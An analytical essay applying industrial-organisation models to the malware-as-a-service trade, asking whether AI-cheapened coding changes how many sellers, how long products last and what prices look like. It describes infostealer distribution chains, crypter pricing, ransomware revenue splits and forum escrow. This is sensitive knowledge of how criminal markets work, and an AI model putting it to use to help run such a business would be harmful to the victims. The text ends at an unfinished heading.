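# Cheaper Development and the Market Structure of Malware-as-a-Service

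## How malware is sold as a service and where its costs lie

Malware-as-a-service (MaaS) is the business of renting out malicious software together with its control panel, updates and support, usually by subscription. The developers rarely attack anyone themselves. Their customers, many of whom could not have written the code, find the victims and profit from them. Criminal tools used to be sold as products. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how the tools were hard to use, so a side trade grew up in helping buyers run them, and producers then found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together.

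Two kinds of malware dominate the trade. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and its users demand payment for the key. An infostealer copies passwords, cookies (the small files that keep a browser logged in) and wallet data from an infected computer and sends them to its operator. *The Malware as a Service ecosystem* (Patsakis, Arroyo and Casino, 2024) reports that the security company Kaspersky counted the malware families offered as a service between 2015 and 2022 and found more ransomware families than any other kind, followed by infostealers.

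Language models have made code cheaper to write, so we might expect new sellers to fill the malware-as-a-service market with cheaper, shorter-lived products. This prediction assumes that writing code makes up a large part of what a seller spends.

### One subscription, from advertisement to stolen data

Suppose two programmers have written an infostealer, which we'll call Magpie, and want to rent it out by the month. They open a sales thread on a criminal forum. The moderators require a security deposit to keep the thread up, and a promoter charges to repeat the advertisement elsewhere. They get a reply from an affiliate, the trade's term for a customer who spreads the malware and profits from the victims. Neither side has reason to trust the other, so the affiliate sends the first month's fee to a guarantor, a forum-approved middleman who holds the money until the product turns out to work.

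The fee gives the affiliate a login to a control panel on the developers' server and the use of a builder, a program that produces customised copies of the malware. It does not cover getting the malware to victims. Secureworks, a security company that surveyed the infostealer trade in 2023, notes that customers of the original version of Raccoon, a popular product, had to arrange their own distribution. Magpie's affiliate therefore pays a crypter seller, who disguises each copy from antivirus programs, and recruits traffers, who steer people on the web towards the malware. Traffers rank low in the hierarchy that Patsakis and colleagues describe, and generally have no access to the stolen data they bring in.

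Somebody looking for a free copy of a game downloads Magpie instead. The program finishes within about a minute, and a new log, the bundle of data from that one computer, appears on the affiliate's panel. The affiliate empties any cryptocurrency wallet in it, perhaps pays a log checker to test the passwords, and then, as a log seller, lists the rest on a log market whose owner probably works on commission. One buyer wants a single company's login, which an access broker will sell on to a ransomware group. (Singh (2026) reports in *The Changing Economics of Cybercrime-as-a-Service*, a view from the security company WithSecure, that brokers increasingly sell live sessions, where the victim has already logged in.) Another buyer splits up the log and sells the accounts one at a time. Raw logs are hard to read, so either buyer may also pay for a parser, a program that sorts the contents. Everyone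 involved takes payment in cryptocurrency and eventually wants ordinary money, so launderers and money mules earn a share by helping to convert it.

Most descriptions of this chain are pieced together from advertisements. Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023), in *Malware Finances and Operations*, tested one link of it by comparing 1.8 million victim records from infostealer logs found online with about half a million listings from Genesis Market, a marketplace whose web domains the FBI seized in April 2023. They picked out the 2,116 listings that included at least five web services no other victim used, and found 106 of these victims, or 5%, in the infostealer logs. The method catches only people with very unusual browsing habits, so the true overlap must be larger. They also found that asking prices rose along the chain, from a median of $5 for a whole infected machine to $7 for a single account.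 The average machine on Genesis came with 48 compromised services, though nobody knows how many of those were sold.

Magpie's developers see none of that step up. They collect the same monthly fee whether the affiliate harvests ten logs or ten thousand.

Ransomware developers usually take a share of each ransom instead. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) uses public Bitcoin transaction records and the leaked internal chats of Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups of 2020 and 2021. At 17 of 32 known Conti payment addresses, the ransom was immediately split between two wallets by an exact percentage. The core group's share ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%; the affiliate kept the rest. For Ryuk, the ransomware that the same people ran earlier, the most common share was 35%. That share is the price of the service, so a move from 35% to 20% would be a steep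 price cut, but 17 split addresses for each brand are too few to rely on.

### Build cost and upkeep cost

A seller has two kinds of cost. Build cost is the one-off cost of writing a first sellable version, which for Magpie consists of the stealer, the builder and the panel. Upkeep cost is the recurring cost of keeping the tool undetected, hosted, supported and paid for.

Evasion has the best price data of any upkeep cost because it is sold separately. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,949 posts about crypters, the tools that disguise malware, on a large Russian-language forum between January 2020 and August 2025. The disguises soon stop working, and some sellers renew theirs every 24 to 48 hours. Customers running malware campaigns budgeted $500 to $3,000 a month for this service, while those who gave up on the market and tried to hire their own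 developer offered $5,000 to $15,000 a month. One vendor charged $600 a month for a crypter and later offered its complete source code for $2,000, a little over three months' rent. This is a single case based on asking prices, but it suggests that code is worth little once nobody maintains it.

The affiliate often pays for the crypter, but the developer also bears some of the cost of evasion. Secureworks, for example, watched Raccoon's developers keep altering the second version of their product to get past detection.

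Selling malware as a service also involves office work. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues compare running a criminal service to ordinary system administration, with its patching, bug-fixing, account-keeping and sales queries. In their 2020 summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they add tasks that legitimate administrators don't face, such as avoiding the police and reacting when a hosting company throws the service out. Collier and colleagues found that the tedium burns people out and that services close as a result, so it directly affects how long products last.

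Gaining trust also costs sellers money. Deposits on the forum that Jeannot and colleagues studied ran from about $500 to $1,800. Newcomers also gave their first customers discounts, or free work in exchange for a public review. A new seller has to bear these costs, which are unrelated to code, before earning much.

Besides their expenses, malware sellers face a constant risk of arrest, which probably grows with their success. In May 2022 the US State Department offered $10 million for information on Conti's members, and in February 2023 the United States and Britain named and sanctioned seven people from Trickbot, a group that overlapped with Conti.

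Conti is a rare case in which leaked records show the size of these costs. Gray and colleagues traced $31.2 million in expenses, of which at least $21.9 million went on salaries. One manager's monthly budget for the side of the business that handled development and infrastructure was $146,294 for 81 people, or about $1,800 each, so even programming was largely a recurring wage expense. The group recruited partly through ordinary job sites, and some of the staff did not know what they were working on. The traced ransoms came to $77.9 million, but affiliates took much of that money. If the most common split had applied throughout, the core group would have kept about $16 million, half of what it spent. The tracing is surely incomplete, since the analysis firm Chainalysis put Conti's takings at $180 million for 2021 alone. We can therefore learn a fair amount about Conti's costs from the leak,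 but very little about its profit. The costs of a two-person infostealer operation would also look quite different from Conti's.

The table sets out which of these costs an AI coding tool could cut directly.

| Cost | Kind | Could an AI coding tool cut it? |
|---|---|---|
| First version of malware, builder and panel | Build | Yes |
| Bug fixes and new features | Upkeep | Yes, minus the extra repairs that machine-written code needs |
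| Evading detection | Upkeep, shared with affiliates | In part, and the evidence conflicts |
| Hosting | Upkeep | Hardly; it saves some server administration |
| Customer support | Upkeep | No, though a chatbot could take routine questions |
| Advertising | Upkeep | Only the wording |
| Forum deposit and reputation | Paid mostly on entry | No |
| Laundering | Upkeep | No |
| Risk of arrest | Upkeep | No |

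The evasion row is the most open to dispute. Making a new variant of a program is a coding task, and Singh expects more skilled criminals to use AI to produce disguised variants themselves, while less skilled ones keep subscribing. If so, AI would reduce a large upkeep cost. However, Singh gives no figures, and Hughes and colleagues, who sampled discussions of AI on open crime forums, found no credible account of a language model making remote-access malware harder to detect. Their sample runs to July 2026 and misses private groups, and people who had succeeded might well keep quiet in public. If every seller can produce variants more cheaply, antivirus companies will also see more of them, and each may evade detection for less time.

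Hughes and colleagues call coding a marginal skill in cybercrime and rate logistics, administration and business sense above it. From January 2026, they saw many forum members start using Anthropic's model Claude for generic programming. Alongside this, they saw complaints about technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that somebody has to repair later, and a series of posts from people who had finished an AI-assisted project but could not make money from it. Sellers in that position have already met the cost of development, so their remaining obstacles are in the other parts of the business.

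### Counting sellers, lifetimes and prices

Three quantities would show whether cheaper code is changing the market, though all three are hard to measure. The first is the number of entrants, meaning new products that come on sale in a given period. The second is a product's lifetime, from its first offer to its disappearance. The third is the price customers pay for a comparable service, whether as a monthly fee or as a share of the takings.

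Researchers usually count entrants by looking for new names in forum advertisements or security companies' reports. Some of those names don't belong to a real product. Experienced members of the forum in the crypter study thought that most crypter sellers were either swindlers or below an acceptable standard. A count of advertisements includes these sellers but leaves out anyone who sells only in private.

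The exit hazard, the chance per month that a product leaves the market, is a convenient measure of product lifetimes. At a steady 5% a month, the average product lasts 20 months. Some products are still on sale when a study ends, and leaving them out makes the average lifetime too short. This error is worst just after a rush of new entrants, when most products are young, which is also when a researcher would be looking for shorter lifetimes.

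A malware product's lifespan can be measured by its name (brand life), its code base (code life) or the people behind it (operator life), and the three can differ. Raccoon's team announced in early 2022 that it was closing, hinting that a member had died in the war in Ukraine. In May it released a second version that Secureworks found to be a substantial rewrite, so the operators and most of the name outlasted the original code. Vidar, another infostealer, was a new brand built on the code of an older one, Arkei. Taurus resembled an earlier product, Predator the Thief, but Secureworks could not say whether the same group had made both or had sold the original to someone else.

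Operators can outlast several brands. Members of the group behind the banking malware Dyre moved on to Trickbot after a takedown in 2015, and Trickbot's people overlapped with those who ran Ryuk and then Conti. Someone counting brands would record an exit when Ryuk wound down and an entry when Conti arrived in 2020, even though the same people ran both. If AI lowers the cost of rewriting malware, such rebrands should become more common, and counts of entrants and exits would rise even if no one new joined the trade.

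Even the date when a malware service leaves the market can be hard to determine. Taurus appeared to go inactive in late 2021, but the largest log market kept selling Taurus logs until February 2023.

List prices can differ from what buyers actually pay, which few outsiders ever see. Introductory discounts lower the real price, while extra charges raise it. Taurus, for example, advertised a single lifetime fee and then billed for each update. Cracked copies of some infostealers also circulate, free to anyone willing to trust them.

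### Who supplies the numbers

Most of the available figures come from people with a commercial interest in them. Sellers' advertisements make the product sound better and the business sound bigger. Jeannot and colleagues say they can document advertised prices and claims but cannot verify sales. Security companies publish most of the remaining figures, and they also benefit when a threat seems new or more alarming. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, and explain the incentives people have to present ordinary events that way.

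University research also often relies on company data. *Tracking What Works* (2026), an academic study of how infostealers reach their victims, is based on 53,896 logs from Flare, a company that monitors criminal markets. The evidence on profits is even weaker. Nurmi and colleagues cite earlier researchers who complained that the field relies on industry and government estimates because it lacks sound measurements.

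Leaked chats like Conti's are better evidence, since nobody wrote them for customers or the press, but a group has to be large or unlucky to end up in a leak. For everything else, trends are the best hope, because an exaggeration that stays the same from year to year distorts them little. Exaggeration about AI has probably not stayed the same, because since late 2022 criminals have been able to make ordinary tools sound new by advertising them as AI-built, and security companies have been able to do the same with ordinary threats.

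## What entry models predict when development gets cheaper

A malware seller has to pay for a product and keep it running whether ten affiliates subscribe or a thousand. Economists call this a fixed cost. *Monopolistic Competition with Outside Goods* (Salop, 1979) sets out a standard model of how many sellers a market can hold when each must cover such a cost. The model was designed for ordinary industries and omits factors that matter a great deal in a criminal market, such as whether buyers trust the seller, but it shows how much a fall in development costs could reduce prices.

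### Sellers around a circle

Affiliates want slightly different things from an infostealer. One may care most about cryptocurrency wallets and another about company logins. In the Salop model, these tastes lie around a circle with a circumference of 1, and L buyers and N sellers are each spaced evenly around it. Each buyer takes one subscription a month. A product at distance x from what a buyer wants is worth tx less to that buyer than a perfect match, so t measures how much buyers care about the differences between products. Each seller pays a marginal cost of c per customer and F a month to stay in the market.

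Salop's model is a circular version of Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of shops and travel costs. Barro (2024), in *Markups and Entry in a Circular Hotelling Model*, points out that Hotelling already meant transport costs as a metaphor for anything that makes a buyer prefer one seller to another at the same price.

Suppose one seller charges p₁ while the neighbours, each 1/N away, charge p. A buyer standing between two sellers is indifferent at the distance x where

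p₁ + tx = p + t(1/N − x)

which puts the border at x = (p − p₁ + t/N)/2t. The seller draws customers from both sides, so there are 2xL of them, or L(p − p₁ + t/N)/t, and each brings in p₁ − c. Raising the price by $1 earns an extra $1 from everyone who stays, but L/t customers leave for a neighbour. Profit peaks where the gain equals the loss, at p − p₁ + t/N = p₁ − c. All the sellers face the same problem and end up at the same price, so p₁ = p and

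price = c + t/N

The term t/N is the markup, the price minus the cost of serving one more customer. Each seller has L/N customers and so earns tL/N² a month before fixed costs. Under free entry, sellers keep arriving until another entrant would earn no profit, which happens when tL/N² = F. Therefore

N = √(tL/F) and markup = √(tF/L)

In an invented example with 1,000 affiliates, t at $1,000, a marginal cost of $50 and a fixed cost of $10,000 a month, the market supports ten sellers, who each charge $150 and have 100 subscribers. If the fixed cost drops to $1,000, the market supports about 32 sellers with about 32 subscribers each, and the price falls to about $82. A tenfold fall in F always multiplies the number of sellers by √10, or about 3.2, and cuts the markup by about 68%. The price falls by less (46% in this example) because the marginal cost hasn't changed.

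Affiliates keep the whole saving. Sellers break even both before and after the change, but those who paid the old development cost shortly before it fell are worse off.

More sellers don't necessarily mean more malware in use, either, so a count of infostealer brands is a poor guide to the number of infected computers. The number of affiliates in the model is fixed, so every customer an entrant gains comes from another seller. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) shows that this kind of business-stealing tends to draw in too many firms. In the Salop model, free entry produces exactly twice the number of sellers that would minimise the combined cost of running products and of mismatched tastes.

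Salop's price formula assumes that each buyer takes exactly one unit. Barro lets buyers purchase more when the price drops and gets nearly the same formula, provided the markup is small, around a tenth or a fifth of marginal cost. The markup on rented software can be several times the marginal cost, so the formula may overstate the price. This matters little if an affiliate needs one subscription whatever it costs.

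The other assumption is that every affiliate buys from some seller. In the example, the worst-matched affiliates lose $50 to mismatch on top of the $150 price, so the service has to be worth at least $200 a month to them. If it is worth less, they are close to dropping out or using a cracked copy, and sellers no longer win customers from each other by cutting prices. Salop found that the usual effects can then reverse, with lower costs raising prices in the long run. With more sellers around the circle, each serves buyers whose tastes it fits more closely, and those buyers will pay more. This might happen in a market of specialists in separate niches, but the ordinary case seems more likely for broadly similar infostealers.

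### How much of the fixed cost is code

A tenfold fall in F is a much bigger change than a tenfold fall in the cost of writing code, because F also includes upkeep. Suppose, for illustration, that AI cuts the build cost by 90% and leaves upkeep unchanged. If build cost makes up 20% of F, then F falls by only 18%, the number of sellers rises by about 10%, and the markup falls by about 9%. If build cost makes up 80% of F, the number of sellers rises by about 89% and the markup falls by about 47%.

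| Build cost as a share of F (invented) | Sellers, build cost down 90% | Markup, build cost down 90% | Sellers, code entirely free | Markup, code entirely free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10% | −9% | +12% | −11% |
| 50% | +35% | −26% | +41% | −29% |
| 80% | +89% | −47% | +124% | −55% |

In the first row, where upkeep is 80% of fixed costs, even free code would increase the number of sellers by only 12%. Cutting upkeep by 22.5% would have the same effect as cutting the build cost by 90%. AI makes first versions cheaper, but whether it also makes evasion and maintenance cheaper is disputed, and so could matter more given how much of the fixed cost is upkeep.

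### How long a product has to last

A developer deciding whether to build something has to ask whether it will stay on sale long enough to repay the work. Let m be the monthly profit after upkeep, B the build cost, h the exit hazard and r the monthly discount rate, which reflects how much less the developer values money that arrives later. A product with a constant exit hazard lasts 1/h months on average, so without discounting it earns m/h over its life. With discounting the figure is m/(r + h), and the developer enters if

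m/(r + h) ≥ B

In another invented example, a product earns a profit of $5,000 a month and the developer doesn't discount future profit. A product that costs $40,000 to build has to last 8 months on average to break even. One that costs $4,000 has to last 0.8 months, or a little over three weeks. With a discount rate of 5% a month, the expensive product would have to last 13 months on average, but the cheap one still less than a month.

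The same rule explains the build share in the table. Rearranged, it requires a monthly profit of at least (r + h)B, which is the build cost expressed as a monthly charge. The fixed cost F is that charge plus upkeep. A $40,000 product with an exit hazard of 5% a month has a build charge of $2,000, so if upkeep is $8,000, the build share is 20% of F. If the same product had a hazard of 20% and upkeep of $2,000, the share would be 80%. Cheaper code therefore matters most in markets where products already have short lives and cost little to run.

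The little evidence on real shares comes from Conti's payroll and the crypter vendor's cheap source code. It suggests that the shares are towards the low end, though neither case involves an infostealer.

### Two ways for lifetimes to shorten

Cheaper development could lower the average lifetime of products without making any existing product leave sooner. Suppose a market has ten established products that last 20 months on average, and cheaper development makes room for ten more that last two months. Replacing the short-lived products as they leave takes five launches a month, while replacing the established ones takes one every two months. The average lifetime of newly launched products falls from 20 months to 3.6, and monthly launches rise elevenfold, although the number of products on sale only doubles. Counting new names in forum advertisements would therefore greatly overstate the growth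 in affiliates' choice of suppliers, which would go from ten products to twenty, half of them established.

The other effect is competition, which raises the exit hazard itself. New sellers push down markups, so weak products that were barely profitable start losing money. Asplund and Nocke (2006), in *Firm Turnover in Imperfectly Competitive Markets*, model an industry in which each firm's efficiency changes randomly over time and the least efficient firms leave. In their model, lower entry costs raise the rates of both entry and exit. Lower fixed costs of production reduce both, because struggling firms can afford to stay open longer. Development is an entry cost and maintenance is largely a production cost, so an AI tool that only writes first versions should shorten lifetimes, whereas one that also handles maintenance could lengthen them.

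Sunk costs, meaning money that a seller cannot recover on leaving, also give firms a reason to stay. A firm that quits must pay them again to return, so it may prefer to keep operating through a bad period. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* compares 31 chemical products and finds more producers where sunk costs were high relative to variable costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. This is consistent with sunk costs keeping firms from leaving. The same reasoning applies to malware, although the two industries are very different. A developer who can rebuild a stealer in a week has little reason to defend a damaged brand. Cheaper development would therefore shorten the life of brands without changing how long their operators stay in business.

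The figure of 0.8 months is also too optimistic for most newcomers, because it assumes full profit from the first day. *Customer Capital and Dynamic Barriers to Entry* (2026) models firms that have fixed costs and can only build a customer base slowly, and finds that this combination protects established firms. Suppose a new stealer has upkeep of $5,000 a month, earns a markup of $100 a month per subscriber and gains ten subscribers a month until it has 100. It loses $10,000 before it covers its monthly upkeep. It has to survive 17 months to repay a $40,000 build cost, and ten months to repay $4,000. The lower build cost shortens the required survival time by less than half, compared with nine-tenths in the simple calculation.

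Some sellers can skip the slow start. An established developer can bring old customers to a new name, and a scammer can collect lifetime fees up front and disappear. If products that last a few weeks become common, these sellers are the most likely to sell them.

### Why the leaders might stay ahead

In Salop's model, every seller pays the same fixed cost and cannot spend more to improve its product. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, by the economist John Sutton, offers a rival theory based on the many industries where sellers spend money on quality or reputation to outdo each other. Sutton calls this spending an endogenous sunk cost because sellers choose how much to spend and cannot recover the money if they leave. When the market grows or entry gets cheaper, the leaders spend more, and small sellers can't keep up. Concentration, the biggest sellers' share of the market, therefore stays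 high however large the market becomes.

A simple contest model, not Sutton's own, reproduces the effect. Suppose affiliates bring in $100,000 a month in total, and a seller who spends x on quality gets a share equal to xᵏ divided by the sum of all sellers' xᵏ. The exponent k describes how strongly spending attracts customers. A seller who spends twice as much as a rival gets twice as many customers at k = 1 and about 2.4 times as many at k = 1.25.

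If N equal sellers each choose their best level of spending, each spends k(N − 1)/N² of the total income. With k = 1.25 and five sellers, each spends 20% of the total, which is all it earns. A sixth seller would make them all lose money, so the market never holds more than five, even if writing the first version costs nothing. With a remaining fixed cost of $10,000 a month, the market supports two sellers, and cutting that cost to $1,000 raises the number to four. At k = 1 there is no such ceiling, and the number of sellers again follows a square-root rule like Salop's.

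The contest also suggests that if AI doubles the quality every seller gets per dollar of development, the sellers' relative positions and spending would stay the same. Affiliates would get a better product, but the market would gain no sellers. Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure*, introduces a parameter called alpha for how far a firm can turn research spending into an advantage, according to *Technological concentrations*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education. Nobody seems to have estimated a similar parameter for malware.

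Two things suggest the advantage is real. Affiliates can judge part of a product's quality by counting the logs it brings in each week, and staying undetected takes continuous work, which a seller with more revenue can better afford. But cracked copies and stolen code let rivals get improvements they didn't pay for. When affiliates use several services at once (multi-homing), a slightly better product may not win all of their business. Popular malware sellers also risk arrest, unlike the leading food brands Sutton first studied. The malware market could therefore stay concentrated while its leading seller keeps changing.

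Sutton's theory is also hard to refute. It predicts a minimum level of concentration but not how far above that minimum a market will be, and Sutton (2007) accordingly calls it a "bounds approach" in *Market Structure*. A market with three big sellers could result from escalating spending on quality, but also from high upkeep costs or a recent round of arrests. Only a market that breaks up into many small sellers, even though quality clearly wins customers, would count strongly against the theory.

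### Bottlenecks and saturation

Both theories describe sellers who can serve any number of customers at the same cost per customer. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) uses case studies to argue that cybercriminals are better understood as entrepreneurs, whose problem is usually growth. Its framework covers the conditions that make a crime possible, barriers to entry, ways to scale up, bottlenecks, reasons defenders fail to stop the crime, and the saturation that eventually limits it.

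Build cost is one barrier to entry. If AI removes it, success depends on the next obstacle, which for a malware seller may well be support or hosting. Such obstacles can also limit how large each seller grows. If one developer can look after only 30 affiliates and doesn't dare hire anyone, a market of 1,000 affiliates needs 34 sellers, however expensive the code is. Many small sellers could therefore reflect the difficulty of running a criminal business rather than cheap development.

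Saturation limits the number of sellers by reducing the number of buyers. As more malware circulates, more logs go on sale and their prices fall, so some affiliates give up. In the Salop model, the number of sellers depends on the ratio of affiliates (L) to fixed costs (F). If build cost is 20% of fixed costs, a 90% cut in build cost lowers fixed costs by 18%, and an 18% drop in the number of affiliates would cancel the entire resulting rise in sellers.

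Criminals' limited access to finance strengthens the case for an AI effect. In their summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson and colleagues note that, unlike other founders, a malware gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, and has to pay for new products out of its own profits. Under the lifetime rule, entry depends only on whether a product will repay its build cost, but a developer with $5,000 in savings cannot start a $40,000 project however profitable it looks. Cutting the cost to $4,000 lets in developers who had lacked the money, so entry could rise by more than the rule implies.

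Hughes and colleagues, who apply the framework to AI, are more doubtful. They add that good ideas spread poorly among criminals and that legitimate technology firms hire away much of the talent. New methods therefore mature slowly, and many fail before reaching any scale.

### Forecasts about criminal firms

Writers on language models and cybercrime disagree on whether the trade will fragment or consolidate. Hughes and colleagues describe two extremes. In the milder one, which they call "vibercrime" after vibe coding (producing software by describing it to a chatbot), entry takes less skill, and the market fills with poor products running on fragile code that their owners don't understand. Business models stay much the same. Skilled programmers become somewhat more productive, though they lose part of the gain because they have to check the model's output, and one programmer might maintain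 projects for several groups at once. This is close to what the Salop model predicts when entrants' products are low quality.

The other extreme, which Hughes and colleagues present as hypothetical, is the "Stand-Alone Complex", a packaged criminal gang of software agents that one person could run. It would bring fierce competition for infected machines, hosting and payment channels, which stay scarce even when code is cheap.

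In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, Garg and Dev agree that AI will bring more people into cybercrime, but they expect the market to consolidate until a few large organisations supply everyone else. Part of their reasoning is about reliability. A ransomware attack needs phishing infrastructure, malware and somebody to deal with victims, and it fails if any of these fails. If five independent suppliers each deliver nine times out of ten, all five deliver only 59% of the time. A group that uses language models to take over some of these jobs, such as customer support, depends on fewer outsiders. Buyers then move to the most reliable supplier, and the others close or join it.

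This is a position paper without a formal model, and the second step of its argument assumes that buyers can tell which seller is more reliable and that prices are equal. The first step could also hurt malware sellers. If AI helps a gang bring work in-house, a skilled affiliate can use it to write a private stealer and stop paying for a subscription. The market for rented malware would then lose some of its best customers, even as the amount of malware grew.

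AI may also change what a victim is worth. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that language models can tailor attacks to each victim, which used to take expert human labour. According to the paper, most such attacks were still too expensive in 2025, but the cost of running a model at a given level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold in three years. Once tailored attacks become profitable, each infected computer earns more, which attracts more affiliates. In the Salop model, quadrupling the number of affiliates doubles the number of sellers and halves the markup, even if the cost of code stays the same.

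### Observations that would tell the predictions apart

Several theories predict a surge of new entrants, so counting entrants cannot distinguish between them. The table compares what each theory predicts if development costs fall sharply and little else changes.

| Observation | Salop: free entry | Sutton: quality race | Anderson and colleagues: bottlenecks bind | Garg and Dev: consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
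| New sellers a year later | Many still trading | Few still trading | Many stuck at a small size | Few still independent |
| Share of the largest sellers | Falls | Holds or rises | Changes little | Rises |
| Price of an established product | Falls towards marginal cost | Holds while the product improves | Changes little | Harder to compare as services merge into bundles |
| Exit hazard of established products | Rises | Changes little | Changes little | Rises for single-service specialists |

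Prices need the most careful interpretation. If sellers compete on quality, the subscription fee might stay at $150 while the product improves every month, and a list of fees would not show that affiliates were getting more for their money. A useful comparison has to follow the same service over time, or at least note which features became standard.

The number of customers per seller can distinguish cheaper development from growing demand. Both bring more sellers and lower markups, but a fall in F leaves each seller with fewer customers, while growth in the number of affiliates leaves each with more. In the invented example, the tenfold fall in F took sellers from 100 subscribers each to 32, whereas a fourfold rise in affiliates would take them to 200. Outsiders rarely see subscriber numbers, though the number of logs on sale from each product gives a rough idea of them.

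A source code leak comes closer to a clean test of these predictions than anything AI has produced. It cuts the cost of building a copy to almost nothing overnight but leaves hosting, support and the risk of arrest unchanged. The comparison with AI is imperfect because everyone who uses leaked code starts from the same program, which antivirus companies can also study. A leak also doesn't reduce the work of maintaining the code, where AI might yet make the larger difference.

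## Trust, entry and prices in forum and darknet markets

An affiliate who subscribes to Magpie, the invented infostealer, has to pay before finding out whether it works. The entry models leave this out because the buyers in them know what each seller offers. On a criminal forum, a buyer sees a nickname and an advertisement. Sellers have reason to be vague, since an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program) loses its value once a buyer can see how it works. The software may also contain a backdoor that sends its author a copy of all the stolen data, and a buyer who is cheated can't go to court.

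### Why cheats might take over

Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio argued in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009) that these conditions ruin a market. They wrote about IRC channels, open chat rooms where people traded stolen card numbers, phishing kits and hacked computers. They started from economist George Akerlof's 1970 theory of the "market for lemons", named after bad used cars.

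Suppose quality q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An owner will sell for anything above q, and a buyer values the same item at 1.5q, so every item should change hands. But if buyers can't see quality, everything sells at one price, p. Only owners who value their goods at less than p will offer them, so the average quality on sale is p/2. A buyer will then pay at most 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. This is less than p at any price, so nobody trades.

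Herley and Florêncio thought this theory fitted IRC better than used cars. They cited a study of one channel where 22% of the posted card numbers failed a simple arithmetic check that genuine numbers pass. Other researchers had found phishing kits that secretly stole from their users. Joining was free, and an exposed cheat, known as a "ripper", could return under a new nickname.

Rippers work like a tax on every purchase. In Herley and Florêncio's worked example, a stolen card number sells for $3.50 and yields $35 if it is genuine, and buyers insist on doubling their money. If a fraction q of the numbers are worthless, then

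35(1 − q) − 3.50 = 3.50

and q is 0.8. The 80% depends on the assumed figures and is not a count of cheats. None of the studies they drew on had observed a single completed sale. But the equation does show how distrust affects prices: if only half the numbers were worthless, the same buyers would pay $8.75. A low price on a criminal market can therefore mean that buyers expect to be cheated, even if production costs haven't changed.

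People avoid this tax, when they can, by returning to partners who have delivered before. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected two tiers, an upper one of gangs and alliances that makes most of the profit and a lower one of newcomers and rippers who crowd the open channels. They saw no reason for an established gang to share its profits with someone who offers only skills that are easy to acquire. If AI makes coding one of those skills, writing malware may no longer get newcomers into the upper tier.

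This problem should be less severe for rented malware than for stolen card numbers, since an affiliate who gets too few logs can cancel after a month. But a developer who secretly keeps a copy of each log is harder to catch.

### How some forums keep trade going

A forum can keep a record of its members' dealings, hold their money and expel them. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) studied a Russian forum, which it calls RuMarket, where these powers seem to have worked. Getting in took about six months because the administrators checked applicants' standing elsewhere. They introduced the checks after a prominent member was arrested in 2013 and had relaxed them by 2017, so the barrier to entry rose and fell for reasons unrelated to the cost of code. The forum punished scammers, and most sellers used escrow, the service that Magpie's guarantor provides.

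RuMarket's buyers also had a partial solution to the inspection problem. Most known software flaws have a number in a public catalogue, so a seller can say which flaw an exploit uses without revealing the code. In a random sample of advertisements, the nine that gave catalogue numbers drew an average of 57.5 replies, compared with 13.8 for the four that described a known flaw without its number. When one member tried to sell an exploit for $3,000, an administrator blocked the sale on the grounds that the exploit was public or soon would be.

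Allodi collected prices from July 2010 to April 2017, leaving out sellers whom the forum had banned or members had reported as rippers. That left 22 sellers and 89 exploits in 38 packages. Allodi reports prices of $150 to $8,000 per exploit, although the paper's tables include a few cheaper ones, down to $25 when the price of a bundle is divided among its contents. The median package of standalone exploits cost $3,000. Exploit kits, which are servers that try several exploits on each visitor, cost a median of $400 to rent for about three weeks.

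New exploits arrived slowly, with a median gap of about six months between exploits for the same company's software. Allodi attributes this to attackers having little economic interest in most flaws, because one more exploit may add few new victims. If so, cheaper development would not bring many more exploits to market, because weak demand is holding sellers back.

The number of sellers grew by about three a year. Over the same period, exploit kit prices fell by about a quarter a year in Allodi's fitted trend, while packages that combined malware with an exploit became more expensive. The kits are the closest thing in the data to malware-as-a-service, and Salop's model would predict their falling prices as the number of sellers grew. But there were only six kits, and Allodi removed an unusually cheap one before fitting the trend.

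We can't learn which of a forum's rules matter by studying one well-run forum. In *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) compared 23. They took 480 people who had been caught from a database of cybercrime cases and searched the forums for their 836 aliases. They called a forum successful if at least one of these people had traded there in the goods or services that led to the case. Nine forums qualified.

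The successful forums were more selective about their sellers. About 86% of them charged for seller status, compared with 55% of the others, and half had sections open only to members who had been vetted or recommended by an existing member, compared with 21%. Working systems for settling disputes were also more common (78% compared with 57%). The only single feature with a statistically significant effect was a neutral mediator, meaning that the administrators who judged disputes did not trade on the forum and so did not have a malware seller's reason to turn away rivals.

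These comparisons are suggestive at best because they cover only 23 forums and use a 10% threshold for significance, and Campobasso and colleagues treat their tests as a guide to discussion. They recorded the forums' rules in late 2022 and early 2023, but the cases date from 2011 to 2021, so some forums may have adopted good rules after the trade those rules are supposed to explain. The method also misses sellers who were never caught. Still, the pattern agrees with *Understanding and Characterizing the Cybercriminal Ecosystem Enabling Attack Innovation at Scale* (Campobasso, 2024), a thesis that studied 13 markets and found that those with more restricted access tended to offer more mature tools.

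Members may demand guarantees that the rules don't mention. In July 2022 a seller on one of the successful forums offered supposedly stolen government spyware for an eight-figure sum. A long-standing member objected that the seller hadn't even deposited $500,000 to $1 million. The crypter sellers in Jeannot and colleagues' study deposited about $1,800 at most. A deposit deters cheating only if it is worth more than the seller could steal, so more expensive goods require larger deposits.

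### How sales are spread across sellers

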